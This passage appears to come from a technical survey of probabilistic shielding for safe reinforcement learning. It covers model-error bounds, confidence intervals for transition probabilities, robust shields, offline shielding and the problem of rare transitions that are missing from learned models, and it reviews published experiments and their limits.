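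3. While they are together, they are either both safe or both unsafe. Their probabilities of staying safe can differ only because of the runs in which they separate.

The model's probability of staying safe for n steps is therefore off by at most

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ nα.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for systems with a fixed policy, including those with infinitely many states. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general. In their worst case, harm is impossible in one system and has probability α at each step in the other, so the gap after n steps is exactly 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. Because the bound holds for every policy, it also applies to the lowest achievable risk, which many shields compute.

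The same bound holds when states are merged into groups, provided that for any two states in a group, the probabilities of moving to any collection of groups differ by at most α. Bian and Abate tested this on a small weather model by dividing humidity into 1,000 intervals. In the finite model, the chance of two rainy days in a row within three days was 36.54%, compared with an exact value of 36.58%.

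A looser rule for merging can fail completely. If 101 ledges have fall risks of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, each differs from its neighbour by only one percentage point, but repeatedly merging neighbours eventually combines a ledge with no risk and one where a fall is certain. Bian and Abate construct a chain of this kind in which two states count as similar under a rule from Abate's earlier work, although one is certain to reach a given outcome within two steps and the other never does.

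### A factor of two

Goodall and Belardinelli apply the bound to a shield that estimates risk from rollouts, which are simulated futures sampled from the learned model. For a total error of ε over n steps, their theorem requires α ≤ ε/n in every state. With 15 steps and an error of 0.1, this gives α of about 0.0067. The number of rollouts must be at least

(2/ε²) · ln(2/δ),

where δ is the accepted probability that the estimate misses its target. At 95% confidence, that is 738 rollouts.

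The requirement on α is too lenient by a factor of two. The 738 rollouts limit the sampling error to 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for errors in the model. But the bound on model error is nα, or 0.1, so the total error could reach 0.15. The proof gives a bound of nα/2, but it defines total variation as half the sum of the differences, and with that definition the preceding lemma gives nα.

Bian and Abate's worst case confirms that nα/2 is wrong. With α = 0.0067 and 15 steps, the two systems differ by about 9.5 percentage points, nearly twice what the proof allows. A total error of 0.1 therefore requires α of about 0.0033. The original figure would be correct only if total variation were defined as the full sum of the differences rather than half of it.

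The follow-up paper, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024), has the right factor. Its condition uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Converted to total variation, the condition guarantees α ≤ ε/(2n).

### How much data the bound requires

For a model learned by counting, Goodall and Belardinelli also calculate how often the agent must try each action in a state to reach a given α:

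(|S|²/α²) · ln(2|A||S|/δ),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With 400 states, 4 actions, α = 0.0067 and 95% confidence, the result is about 4 × 10¹⁰ visits to each state-action pair. A robot that made one visit per second would need more than 1,200 years for a single pair. The stricter α of 0.0033 quadruples the number.

Much of this requirement comes from assuming that an action can lead to any of the 400 states. Goodall and Belardinelli note that in a grid world with only four possible next states, 4 can replace |S|. This lowers the requirement to about 2.3 million visits, or 9.3 million with the stricter α.

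Even that figure is a worst case. Crossing the ledge has only two outcomes, so Hoeffding's inequality gives about 41,500 crossings for α = 0.0067. A standard normal approximation, which accounts for falls being rare, gives about 1,700. The robot would still fall about 34 times during those 1,700 crossings.

Keeping the total error the same over twice as many steps requires halving α, which quadruples the number of visits needed.

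A shield can use the error bound to reduce unsafe permissions, but this leads to more needless blocks. Suppose the owner accepts a 20% risk over the next 15 steps and the estimate may be off by up to 10 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield subtracts the possible error from the limit, so it blocks every action with an estimated risk above 10%. This prevents unsafe permissions as long as the error bound holds, but it can also block an action whose true risk is 15%. If the owner accepts only a 5% risk, the shield cannot approve anything, because even an action with an estimated risk of zero might have a true risk of 10%.

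No value of α protects against wrong safety labels or dangers beyond the horizon. A change in the environment can also invalidate an α that was correct when the builder measured it.

### Why average accuracy proves little

The bound requires every prediction to be accurate, but accuracy tests typically measure average error. Suppose a model with 400 states and 4 actions makes 1,600 predictions, of which 1,599 are perfect. The last gives a fall probability of 0 when the true probability is 1. The average total variation distance is 1/1,600, or about 0.0006, less than a tenth of the 0.0067 in the theorem. Yet the shield allows the action with the wrong prediction, and an agent that takes it always falls.

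Testing the model on recorded runs does not solve the problem, because the test gives most weight to the states the agent visits most often, and a careful agent seldom visits dangerous ones. A model can therefore score well because the test contains hardly any transitions from dangerous states.

Poor average accuracy can also be misleading, because the errors may be in states that don't affect safety. For example, a robot that never leaves the ground floor does not need a good model of the roof. Goodall and Belardinelli require the model to be accurate in every state, but they call this requirement "quite strong" and suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough.

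Brorholt and colleagues measured the average total variation distance between their learned models and the true ones during training. This distance fell most at the first update. Afterwards, the estimates for the most important transitions kept improving, but this barely changed the average because those transitions were a small part of the model. Brorholt and colleagues also point out that a perfect estimate of every transition is not desirable, since the agent would have to take risks to get it.

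A builder who wants a guarantee therefore needs error limits for individual transitions. Heck and colleagues similarly say that combining their shields with learned models can provide provable safety if formal guarantees of the model's accuracy are available.

### What happens when the shield looks further ahead

Brorholt and colleagues tested ten horizons between 6 and 200 steps. The shield allowed an action if, according to the learned model, the agent could still avoid harm within the horizon with at least 95% probability. They trained agents 100 times for each setting and evaluated the final policies.

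In "crossroads", the agent starts by choosing between a safe road and a dangerous one that gives more reward, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, which can pull it in. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can end the episode early by taking an exit.

| Horizon | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
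|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

At every horizon up to 75, the shielded agent in crossroads took the dangerous road and had exactly the same results as an agent without a shield. From a horizon of 100, which covers the whole road, it always took the safe one.

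The abrupt change suggests that most of the harm occurs late. Brorholt and colleagues describe a risk of slipping at every step, but if the 40.1% were spread evenly over the road, about 6% would fall within the first 12 steps, enough for a 12-step horizon to block the dangerous road.

In gravity, each increase in the horizon reduced both harm and reward. Some of the reward was lost by avoiding real danger, since an unshielded agent earned 30.35 but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. Much of the rest was lost to needless blocks. With a horizon of 100, a shield that used the true probabilities earned 19.86, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. The learned shield was only slightly safer, at 4.0%, but earned less than half as much. At every step it used the worst probabilities compatible with its estimates, so its excess caution probably accumulated over the horizon as the errors in the nα bound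 do.

The horizon made little difference to safety in the other three environments. In one of them, where one aircraft has to avoid another, episodes end after 20 steps, so looking more than 20 steps ahead cannot reveal any new danger.

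## Building uncertainty about probabilities into the shield

A log without falls may only reflect good luck. Even if each crossing of a ledge carries a 10% risk of falling, 20 crossings would pass without a fall about 12% of the time. A shield can guard against this by replacing each estimated probability with an interval and judging every action by the worst probabilities inside the intervals.

### From counts to intervals

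The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every probability that the observed count does not make implausible. At 95% confidence, its upper end is the risk at which so few falls would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its lower end is the risk at which so many falls would have a probability of only 2.5%, or zero if there were no falls. After n crossings without a fall, the upper end u therefore solves

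(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.025, so u = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

Suppose the owner accepts a 5% risk per decision. After 50 crossings without a fall, u is 7.1%, so the shield blocks crossing. After 100, u is 3.6%, so the shield allows crossing.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler interval, which extends √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)) to either side of the observed frequency.

| Crossings, none with a fall | Clopper–Pearson upper bound | Hoeffding upper bound |
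|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8% | 30.4% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 19.2% |
| 72 | 4.99% | 16.0% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 13.6% |
| 738 | 0.5% | 5.0% |

Reaching the 5% limit takes 72 fall-free crossings with Clopper–Pearson and 738 with Hoeffding. Hoeffding needs so many more because its margin is the same for every observed frequency, so it has to be wide enough for a probability of 50%, where results vary most. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compared several such methods and found that Clopper–Pearson always needed fewer samples than Hoeffding. It also gave the tightest bounds for probabilities close to 0 or 1, such as the risk of a rare accident.

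If the true risk of a fall is 2%, the robot has only a 23% chance of completing 72 crossings without one. One fall raises the requirement to 110 crossings, and two falls raise it to 142. Until the robot meets the requirement, the shield blocks crossings unnecessarily, since a 2% risk is within the owner's limit.

The confidence level no longer holds if the builder checks the bound after 72 crossings, continues to 110 if there was a fall, and so on until the ledge passes. A ledge with a true risk just above 5% has a 2.5% chance of passing at 72 crossings. If the builder also checks at 110 and 142, the ledge's chance of passing at least once is 4.8%, and with unlimited checks it would eventually pass. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in most published methods that alternate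 between sampling a model and checking it, and say that it invalidates those methods' proofs. The builder can avoid it by fixing the number of crossings in advance or by using a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, are all correct however long sampling continues. Kueffner and colleagues' tool, which uses such sequences, needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool.

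### Sharing the confidence among many transitions

A shield depends on many transition probabilities at once. With 1,000 separate 95% intervals, about 50 could be wrong, and an agent seeking reward may well find an action whose risk the model understates. The confidence level therefore has to apply to all the intervals jointly.

The usual method, described in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), divides the permitted error probability equally among all transitions. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the individual error probabilities. A map with 400 states, 4 actions and 4 possible next states for each action has 6,400 transitions, so a total error probability of 5% allows each interval only 0.00078%.

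This raises the requirement, but the increase is only logarithmic in the number of transitions. The robot now needs 243 fall-free crossings by the Clopper–Pearson method, up from 72, or 2,491 by Hoeffding's inequality.

Some transitions need no share. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) gives none to transitions that are certain to occur. Meggendorfer and colleagues add that an action with two outcomes needs only one interval, because if the probability of falling is between 0% and 4%, the probability of arriving must be between 96% and 100%. Their method also skips probabilities that cannot affect the result. For example, if one action in a state is certain to reach the goal, it skips the probabilities for the other actions in that state. These savings, together with tighter intervals, cut the number of samples by up to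 two orders of magnitude in their experiments.

### Finding the worst probabilities

With an interval for every transition, the model is an interval MDP. The shield now needs the lowest risk the agent can achieve in each state if the environment always picks the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow. The robust Bellman equation defines this risk. It is 1 for an unsafe state, and for any other state s it is

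risk(s) = min over actions a of [ max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · risk(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of probability distributions over next states that fit the intervals for action a in state s. The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The minimum represents the agent's choice of action, and the maximum represents an adversary's choice of probabilities.

When crossing has only two outcomes, the adversary takes the upper bound on the risk of falling. With three outcomes, it must also choose how to divide the remaining probability between the other two. Suppose the robot can also end up hanging from the edge, where its risk of falling is 30%. Once it reaches Goal, the risk is zero, because it can take the detour on every later delivery.

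| Next state | Estimate | Interval | Risk from there | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Hanging | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Fallen | 0.01 | 0 to 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

To find the worst case, start with all the lower bounds, which add up to 0.92. The adversary can distribute the remaining 0.08, and it fills the most dangerous state first. Fallen takes 0.04 and reaches its upper bound. Hanging takes the other 0.04, which brings it to 0.06. The worst-case risk of crossing is therefore

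0.90 · 0 + 0.06 · 0.3 + 0.04 · 1 = 0.058.

Under a 5% limit, the shield blocks the crossing. The point estimates give a risk of 0.05 · 0.3 + 0.01 = 0.025, so a shield built from them would have allowed the crossing. Adding up the upper bounds of the two harmful outcomes would have given 0.07, which is too cautious because the probabilities would then sum to more than 1.

The lowest achievable risk at the Ledge is still zero, because going back is safe. Robust value iteration is ordinary value iteration with this worst-case calculation in every update. PRISM and a similar program, Storm, can run it for interval MDPs.

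The adversary chooses the probabilities separately for every state and action. Even if two ledges are made of the same stone, the adversary can assume probabilities at one that contradict the data from the other. According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, models that link the uncertain probabilities of different states can avoid this, but finding the best policy for them is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to exist.

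### A guarantee for the whole run

In the same paper, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues extend their earlier shield based on violation budgets, in which the agent divides its remaining permitted risk among the possible next states. The earlier shield assumed known probabilities, while the new one applies the same budget rules to the worst-case probabilities within intervals learned from samples before training.

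Suppose the robot has a total risk budget of 5% and a log of 100 crossings without a fall. The shield counts the first crossing as a 3.6% risk, which leaves 1.4%. It then allows a second crossing with a probability of about 39%. When the shield was given the true risk of 2%, it allowed two crossings and a third with a probability of 54%. The cautious version limits the actual risk to about 2.8%, leaving almost half of the budget unused.

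The shield is provably sound. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every agent that follows the shield's rules stays within the total limit, during and after training, and always has a permitted choice. If the intervals hold with 95% confidence, so does the guarantee. This means that at most 5% of logs would lead to a faulty shield, not that a given shield fails in 5% of runs.

A shield exists only if the worst-case risk from the starting state is within the limit. With too few samples, the probability intervals are so wide that the worst-case risk exceeds the limit, and the builder has to collect more data or accept a higher risk.

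They also prove that the best policy under the shield earns nearly as much as the best safe policy, but on more conditions:

- The worst-case risk at the start must be strictly below the limit.
- The shield's simplified model may leave out details only if the history of simplified states still reveals them. Otherwise the best safe policy might take a risk depending on something the shield cannot observe.
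- Rewards must be bounded. If later rewards count as much as early ones, the total reward must be bounded, the environment must be finite, and the learned model must contain exactly the transitions that can really occur.

For rewards that lie between −Z and Z and lose value by a factor γ at each step, the loss is at most 2Zε/(1 − γ). If the shield's risk calculation is exact, ε is the smallest value, over all numbers of steps T, of

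γᵀ + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ).

Here η is the largest total variation distance between the true probabilities and any that the intervals allow. Δ is the largest gap between the lowest achievable risks in the learned and true models, and κ is the margin by which some policy stays below the limit in the worst case. With more data, η and Δ shrink, and so does the possible loss.

The bound is weak for realistic amounts of data. With γ = 0.95, κ = 0.04 and η = 0.01, ε is about 0.97 even if Δ is zero. Since 2Z/(1 − γ) is the largest difference in reward that any two policies could have, the theorem then rules out almost nothing. Reducing η to 0.001 takes roughly 100 times as much data and only lowers ε to 0.63. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much reward the shield loses.

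### Point estimates and intervals compared

The researchers ran experiments in three environments, with two versions of each. In media streaming, an agent chooses between a slow and a fast connection to keep a buffer from running empty. In the colour bomb grid, the agent looks for coloured goals among bombs, and in Pacman it collects coins while a ghost chases it.

| Environment | Safety rule | Accepted risk | States in the safety model |
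|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast connection at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, random danger | Keep a danger level at 20 or below | 50% | 2,222 |
| Colour bomb grid | Never enter a bomb cell | 50% | 225 |
| Colour bomb grid, timed rule | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for the next step | 1% | 4,950 |
| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 5% | 4,624 |
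| Slippery Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 50% | 4,624 |

Most of these fit the conditions for near-optimality better than the second does. In Pacman, the safety model leaves out the coins, but the remaining coins can be inferred from Pacman's past positions. In media streaming with random danger, the safety model leaves out the buffer. The theorem doesn't apply there because the buffer's level also changes at random and so can't be inferred from the history.

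The experiment compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, and another used the observed frequencies as point estimates. The other two used Clopper–Pearson intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. One of these was given the set of existing transitions, while the other inferred it from an assumed minimum probability. The learned shields used 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state.

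The interval shields met the safety requirement wherever there were enough data to build them. With few samples, they were safer than required but earned less reward. As the number of samples grew, their rewards approached those of the shield built with the true probabilities. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples were not enough to build an interval shield.

The shield with point estimates often earned a high reward, including in Pacman, but it frequently broke the safety requirement with small and medium samples. Part of the reason is that even slightly underestimating the risk puts an agent over the limit if it takes all the risk it is allowed. The agent also chooses among many actions, some of which look safe only by chance. If 100 ledges each had a true risk of 10% and were crossed 10 times, about 35 would show no falls, and the shield would treat them as free of risk.

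The tests are less informative about the exact level of safety. The researchers trained with three random seeds and evaluated on 15 episodes. Even if all 15 episodes were safe, the risk could be as high as 21.8% (Clopper–Pearson method, 95% confidence). If all 45 episodes across the three seeds were safe, the bound would still be 7.9%, above the limits in Pacman and in the timed bomb rule. Small tests can also make a good shield look bad. A policy with a true risk of 5% has a 54% chance of at least one violation in 15 episodes, and a single violation lowers its measured safety to 93%. The point-estimate shield's failures are convincing because they occurred repeatedly and the interval shields did not show them. For the interval shields, the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the 15 episodes.

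The data also came from a simulator, where the researchers could sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. At 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, the colour bomb grid alone would need 22.5 million samples.

### When no new data can be collected

A hospital or a factory may have years of records but no opportunity to experiment. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent entirely on such records. The policy that produced them is called the baseline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build a shield for this setting in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

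They start from safe policy improvement, a family of methods for finding a policy that, with high probability, earns at least about as much reward as the baseline. One of these methods, SPIBB, keeps the baseline's behaviour for actions that are rare in the data and optimises the rest. "Safe" here refers only to reward, so if the baseline sometimes takes a dangerous action that is rare in the data, the new policy will keep taking it.

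The new method adds a shield in four steps:

1. Estimate every transition probability and put a Hoeffding interval around it, with an overall confidence of 90%. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and note that tighter intervals may be possible.
2. For each action, compute the worst-case probability of reaching a target state without first entering an unsafe one, assuming the agent then acts as safely as possible.
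3. Block the action if this probability is not above 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk per decision.
4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline, divide their probability equally among the allowed actions, and run SPIBB from this corrected baseline.

The user must supply the unsafe states, the target states and the list of possible transitions. The user can then be at least 90% confident that every action that passes the threshold would also pass it under the true probabilities. Unlike the budget shield, this shield does not limit the total risk of a run.

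The guarantee assumes that every state has an action that passes. If no action passes in a state, the shield allows the actions closest to passing. This fallback probably matters a lot with small datasets. Frozen Lake, one of the test environments, is an 8×8 grid with holes and a slippery surface, where each action has up to three outcomes. By the formula in step 1, the dataset must contain at least about 120 uses of an action next to a hole before the interval's margin shrinks to the accepted risk of 20%. In the smallest datasets, the shield may therefore have relied on the fallback in many states.

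Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times in four environments:

- random MDPs with 50 states, including five traps
- Wet Chicken, where a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall
- Frozen Lake
- a Pacman maze with two ghosts and almost 118,000 states

The experiments compared shielded and unshielded versions of SPIBB and of DUIPI, a method that penalises actions of uncertain value. The accepted risk was 1% in Pacman and 20% in the other environments.

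With small datasets, the shielded methods earned more reward on average than the unshielded ones. They generally also did better in the worst 1% of runs, where the improvement tended to be larger. In Pacman, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With large datasets, the two usually earned similar rewards.

In Frozen Lake, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative reward, but with little data their policies avoided the holes and never reached the goal. An agent that is still exploring could collect more data and relax such a shield during training. Here, a needless block lasts until the dataset changes, so a delivery robot with only 50 recorded crossings would keep taking the detour.

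These results show that the shield improved the policies, but they do not measure how often the agents reached unsafe states. Galesloot and colleagues judged safety from the reward, which is negative only for unsafe states. A policy with a negative average reward must therefore reach them sometimes, but so can a policy with a positive average if its gains outweigh the penalties. The shield also had an advantage in the comparison because it was given the possible transitions and the unsafe states. No shield in these tests used point estimates, so the benefit of using intervals remains unclear.

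In some environments, the corrected baseline performed worse as the dataset grew, because narrower intervals let more actions pass the fixed threshold. Galesloot and colleagues chose θ to work well with small datasets, where wide intervals add a large safety margin. With more data, this margin shrinks, and the agent can come closer to the 20% risk that the threshold allows at each decision.

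## Rare transitions missing from the learned model

An interval can make up for a badly estimated probability only if the transition is in the model. If the list of transitions comes from a log, a dangerous transition that never occurred in the log gets no interval. If the true risk of a fall is 2% per crossing, the probability that a log of 100 crossings contains no fall is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. In a model built from such a log, crossing leads only to Goal, so a zero-risk shield permits it on every delivery. Rarer dangers are missing more often, and at a risk of 0.1%, about 90% of logs of 100 crossings would contain no fall.

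Omitting a dangerous transition from the model is worse than underestimating its probability. Under a violation budget, a crossing whose risk is underestimated still uses some of the budget, so the robot eventually has to stop crossing. If the model puts the risk at zero, crossing uses none of the budget, so the robot can keep crossing indefinitely and in the long run is certain to fall.

### Why a log cannot prove that a danger is absent

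A log of safe crossings is always consistent with a small enough risk of falling, no matter how many crossings it contains. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on an unseen transition's probability shrinks as samples accumulate but never reaches zero.

A small remaining bound may be acceptable over a fixed number of steps, but not over unlimited time. After 10,000 detours without a fall, the upper bound on the risk of one detour is about 0.037%. The worst-case risk is then 3.6% over the next 100 detours, 97.5% over the next 10,000 and 100% if the robot keeps going forever. Yet if a fall on the detour is impossible, the true risk is zero however long the robot runs. Kueffner and colleagues state the general result that missing a single transition, however improbable, can change a probability from 0 to 1. Therefore, without further knowledge of the system, no method can give a PAC guarantee for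 unlimited time from finitely many samples.

An absolute ban on harm has the same problem at any horizon, because the builder can't determine from the log alone which unobserved transitions to keep in the model. If the builder keeps them all, any action in any state might lead to Fallen, and no shield can enforce the ban. If the builder drops them all, the model may omit a real transition to Fallen.

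### Assuming a minimum probability

The usual remedy is to assume that every real transition has at least some minimum probability, p_min. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies this assumption by adding up the lower bounds on the probabilities of all the outcomes observed for an action. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another real transition, so the model can omit the unobserved ones.

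If all n samples had the same outcome, its lower bound at 95% confidence is 0.025^(1/n), so the condition becomes

n > ln(0.025) / ln(1 − p_min).

For a minimum of 0.01, this gives 368 samples. For 0.0001, it gives about 37,000.

These numbers apply to one action in one state. On a map with 400 states and 4 actions, a builder who doesn't know the transition graph (the list of states that can follow each action) has to allow for 400 · 400 · 4 = 640,000 possible transitions. Dividing the 5% error probability among them raises the requirement for every action:

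| Assumed minimum | Samples for a single action | Samples per action on the whole map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 183 | 845 |
| 0.01 | 368 | 1,698 |
| 0.001 | 3,688 | about 17,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 37,000 | about 171,000 |

With 1,600 combinations of state and action, the last row comes to about 273 million samples, which would take more than eight years to collect at one per second.

Identical outcomes are also the easiest case. If crossing led to Goal 90% of the time and left the robot hanging from the edge 10% of the time, each outcome's lower bound would be some margin below its observed frequency. It would then take about 14,000 crossings for the sum of the bounds to exceed 0.99 for this action alone.

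A simpler test avoids this increase. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) uses the fact that the probability of missing a transition of probability p_min or more in n samples is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. If p_min is 0.01 and the allowed error probability is 5%, 299 crossings without a fall are enough to rule out a fall, regardless of their other outcomes. Ruling out all unseen outcomes at once takes no more than 757 crossings, because at most 100 outcomes can each have a probability of 1% or more.

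The assumption of a known minimum transition probability settles which transitions exist, but not how likely they are. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that must eventually reach a target. Under this assumption, finitely many samples reveal the steps towards the target, but verifying that the agent will reach it still requires estimating the probabilities.

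### If the minimum is wrong

Suppose the builder assumes a minimum probability of 1%, but the true risk of falling is 0.1%. The probability of no fall in 368 crossings is then about 69%. If none occurs, the builder removes the fall from the model, supposedly with 95% confidence, and the shield permits unlimited crossings. The probability of at least one fall in the next 1,000 crossings is 63%.

Later data can expose the mistake only after an accident happens. One fall in 1,000 crossings gives an upper bound of about 0.56%, which is below the assumed minimum of 1%. The builder then has to add the fall back to the model and recheck every other transition that the same minimum ruled out. The experiments with robust shields did not test a false minimum, because the shield that inferred the graph received a correct one.

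A minimum transition probability that holds in the environment can stop holding when the model is simplified. In the building with two ledges, the front ledge had no falls and the back ledge had a 20% risk, so a minimum of 10% would hold for each ledge separately. Once the learner merges them, the probability of a fall in the log is 2%, which is below that minimum. The problem can be worse in a continuous system, because an action may reach a thin edge of a neighbouring cell with an arbitrarily small probability.

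Opinions differ on whether the minimum transition probability is easier to know than the transition graph. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) treats the minimum as the lighter assumption. Ashok and colleagues give the example of chemical reactions, where chemists typically know bounds on the reaction rates. Kueffner and colleagues mostly agree, but they note that when uncertain forces determine the probabilities, as with error rates, engineers may know what can happen without knowing how rarely. Many accidents that a shield should prevent seem closer to this second case. For example, an engineer knows that a brake can fail but would seldom have a reliable lower limit on how often it does.

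### How a shield limits its own data

An active shield affects which transitions later logs contain. If it wrongly permits crossing, the robot keeps crossing, and a fall eventually appears in the log. But the log gains no further crossings if the shield wrongly blocks them, so the error persists and anything the robot could reach only by crossing stays unknown.

These gaps can also lead a shield to permit unsafe actions. During training, Tappler and colleagues treat untried actions as harmless and calculate risk as if the agent will act as safely as possible later. Together, these rules can make a dangerous state look safe. If the robot had never tried waiting on the Ledge, waiting there would count as harmless. Walking to the Ledge would then appear risk-free, even if the gate locked behind the robot and the ledge crumbled under anyone who stood still.

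The finished shield uses a stricter rule that counts untried actions as violations, so they no longer wrongly appear safe. The rule also makes earlier blocks permanent, because if the training shields kept the agent from trying an action, the finished shield forbids it for lack of data.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. Tappler and colleagues compared shielded with unshielded agents, but did not compare models learned from each kind of agent's traces. A shortage of data near the pits would fit the uneven results in their largest zigzag world, but they leave the cause to future work. A direct test would be to learn one model from each kind of trace, with equal amounts of data, and count the missing transitions. Letting the agent explore outside the shield would fill some of the gaps but cause more accidents.

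### Rare events and average error

A model learned by counting at least includes every fall in the log, but a neural network may miss some because it usually learns by minimising its average prediction error, which rare events hardly affect.

Suppose a log of 100,000 transitions includes 1,000 crossings of the ledge, 20 of which end in a fall. A network that always predicts a zero probability of falling has a mean squared error of 20/100,000, or 0.0002. A network that correctly predicts a 2% probability for every crossing, and zero for all other transitions, has an error of 0.000196. Learning the danger of the ledge reduces the error by only 0.000004, and a slightly better prediction of everyday movement can easily reduce it by more.

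If the network predicts only one next state, training with squared error pushes that prediction towards the mean of the possible outcomes. If a robot has a 2% chance of falling 3 metres during a crossing, the mean outcome is a point 6 centimetres below the far side. No crossing ends there, and a shield that checked only this prediction would not detect the risk of a fall.

Builders can instead train the network with logarithmic loss, which is based on the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. This heavily penalises a network for giving near-zero probability to a fall that happened. Builders can also give falls extra weight. Neither method helps with a fall that is missing from the training data. The calculation above shows only that training puts little pressure on a network to represent rare dangers. Experiments are needed to measure how often trained networks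 fail to represent them.

### Knowing the graph or sampling to find it

If an engineer can list the possible outcomes of every action, nobody has to infer from the log which outcomes are impossible. The engineer adds the fall to the model before the first crossing, and the shield starts with a wide interval for its probability. If the safety rule forbids any chance of a fall, the shield doesn't need the interval.

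Knowing only the number of outcomes helps. If crossing has two outcomes and the log contains only Goal, the builder knows that one is missing and can treat it as unsafe until it is observed. Ashok and colleagues measured how much this helps on 16 benchmarks, using an algorithm that samples a system and computes an interval for the probability of reaching a target. They ran it for up to 30 minutes on each benchmark, once with the number of outcomes and once with only a minimum probability.

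When the algorithm was given the number of outcomes, the interval shrank to a width below 0.1 on 14 benchmarks within six minutes, and on 8 of these the algorithm found the exact value. When it was given only the minimum transition probability, the width fell below 0.1 on 6 benchmarks in the full half hour and did not shrink on 5. On one benchmark with 2,954 states, the final width was 0 with the number of outcomes and 0.87 with only the minimum. None of these benchmarks involved a shield, but a shield needs the same kind of calculation, and wide intervals would make it block more actions. The advantage depends on the engineer giving the correct number of outcomes, because declaring only one outcome for crossing when there are more would leave a transition out of the model.

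When the transition graph is unknown, a program can learn it by deliberately sampling rarely used actions. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) describes a procedure that computes a policy for reaching each state, then repeats that policy until it has tried every action there often enough to declare the unseen transitions absent. The number of trials again depends on an assumed minimum transition probability, so targeted sampling still relies on that assumption. It provides the required samples even in states that a reward-seeking agent would seldom visit.

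This works well in a simulator. A physical robot, however, has to fall to discover that it can, which takes 50 crossings on average if the risk of falling is 2% per crossing. Kueffner and colleagues, whose tool also steers its sampling, say that their setting includes exploring unsafe states. They add that a system that can restart only from its initial state gets few samples from regions it rarely reaches, and that all these methods need to observe the exact state at every step.

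### Testing several models against reality

Another approach is to build several models and distrust any action on which they disagree. This may fail for a danger that is missing from the data. If five models count transitions in the same log, and that log contains no falls, all five estimate the risk of a fall as zero, so their agreement doesn't show that the action is safe. Neural networks that start from different random values may disagree more where data are scarce, but none of them is guaranteed to predict a fall.

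The models are more useful if they represent different hypotheses. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of candidate models. Each consists of differential equations for the environment, rules for choosing actions and a machine-checked proof that the rules keep the system safe if the equations are right. Engineers can generate candidates by making likely changes to a first model, such as adding a disturbance or letting a stationary obstacle move. The set can therefore include dangers that no one has yet observed.

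At every step, the algorithm does three things:

1. It deletes each model that the last observed transition contradicts.
2. It allows only actions that are safe under every remaining model.
3. It lets the agent choose among these actions.

The restrictions are strictest at the start and loosen as the algorithm rules out models. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the initial candidates is accurate and some action is always safe under all the remaining ones. In a second version, the algorithm sometimes requires an action that distinguishes between models. If every state has a safe action that distinguishes a wrong model from the accurate one, the probability of eliminating the wrong model approaches 1.

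One test of the method used a simulated cruise control that has to keep its distance from the car in front. An unknown factor, which could change only between episodes, affected how strongly the car responded to acceleration commands. Across 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations. It avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier method that relied on a single model, and earned much more reward. The candidate models included the true one by design, so the test confirms the theorem but doesn't show how the method performs when every candidate is wrong.

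In that case, observations may eventually contradict all the candidates. Taken literally, step 2 then permits every action, because there are no models left to check actions against. The classical shield similarly stops blocking actions in its paradise state. An implementation would need a separate rule for an empty candidate set, such as an emergency stop.

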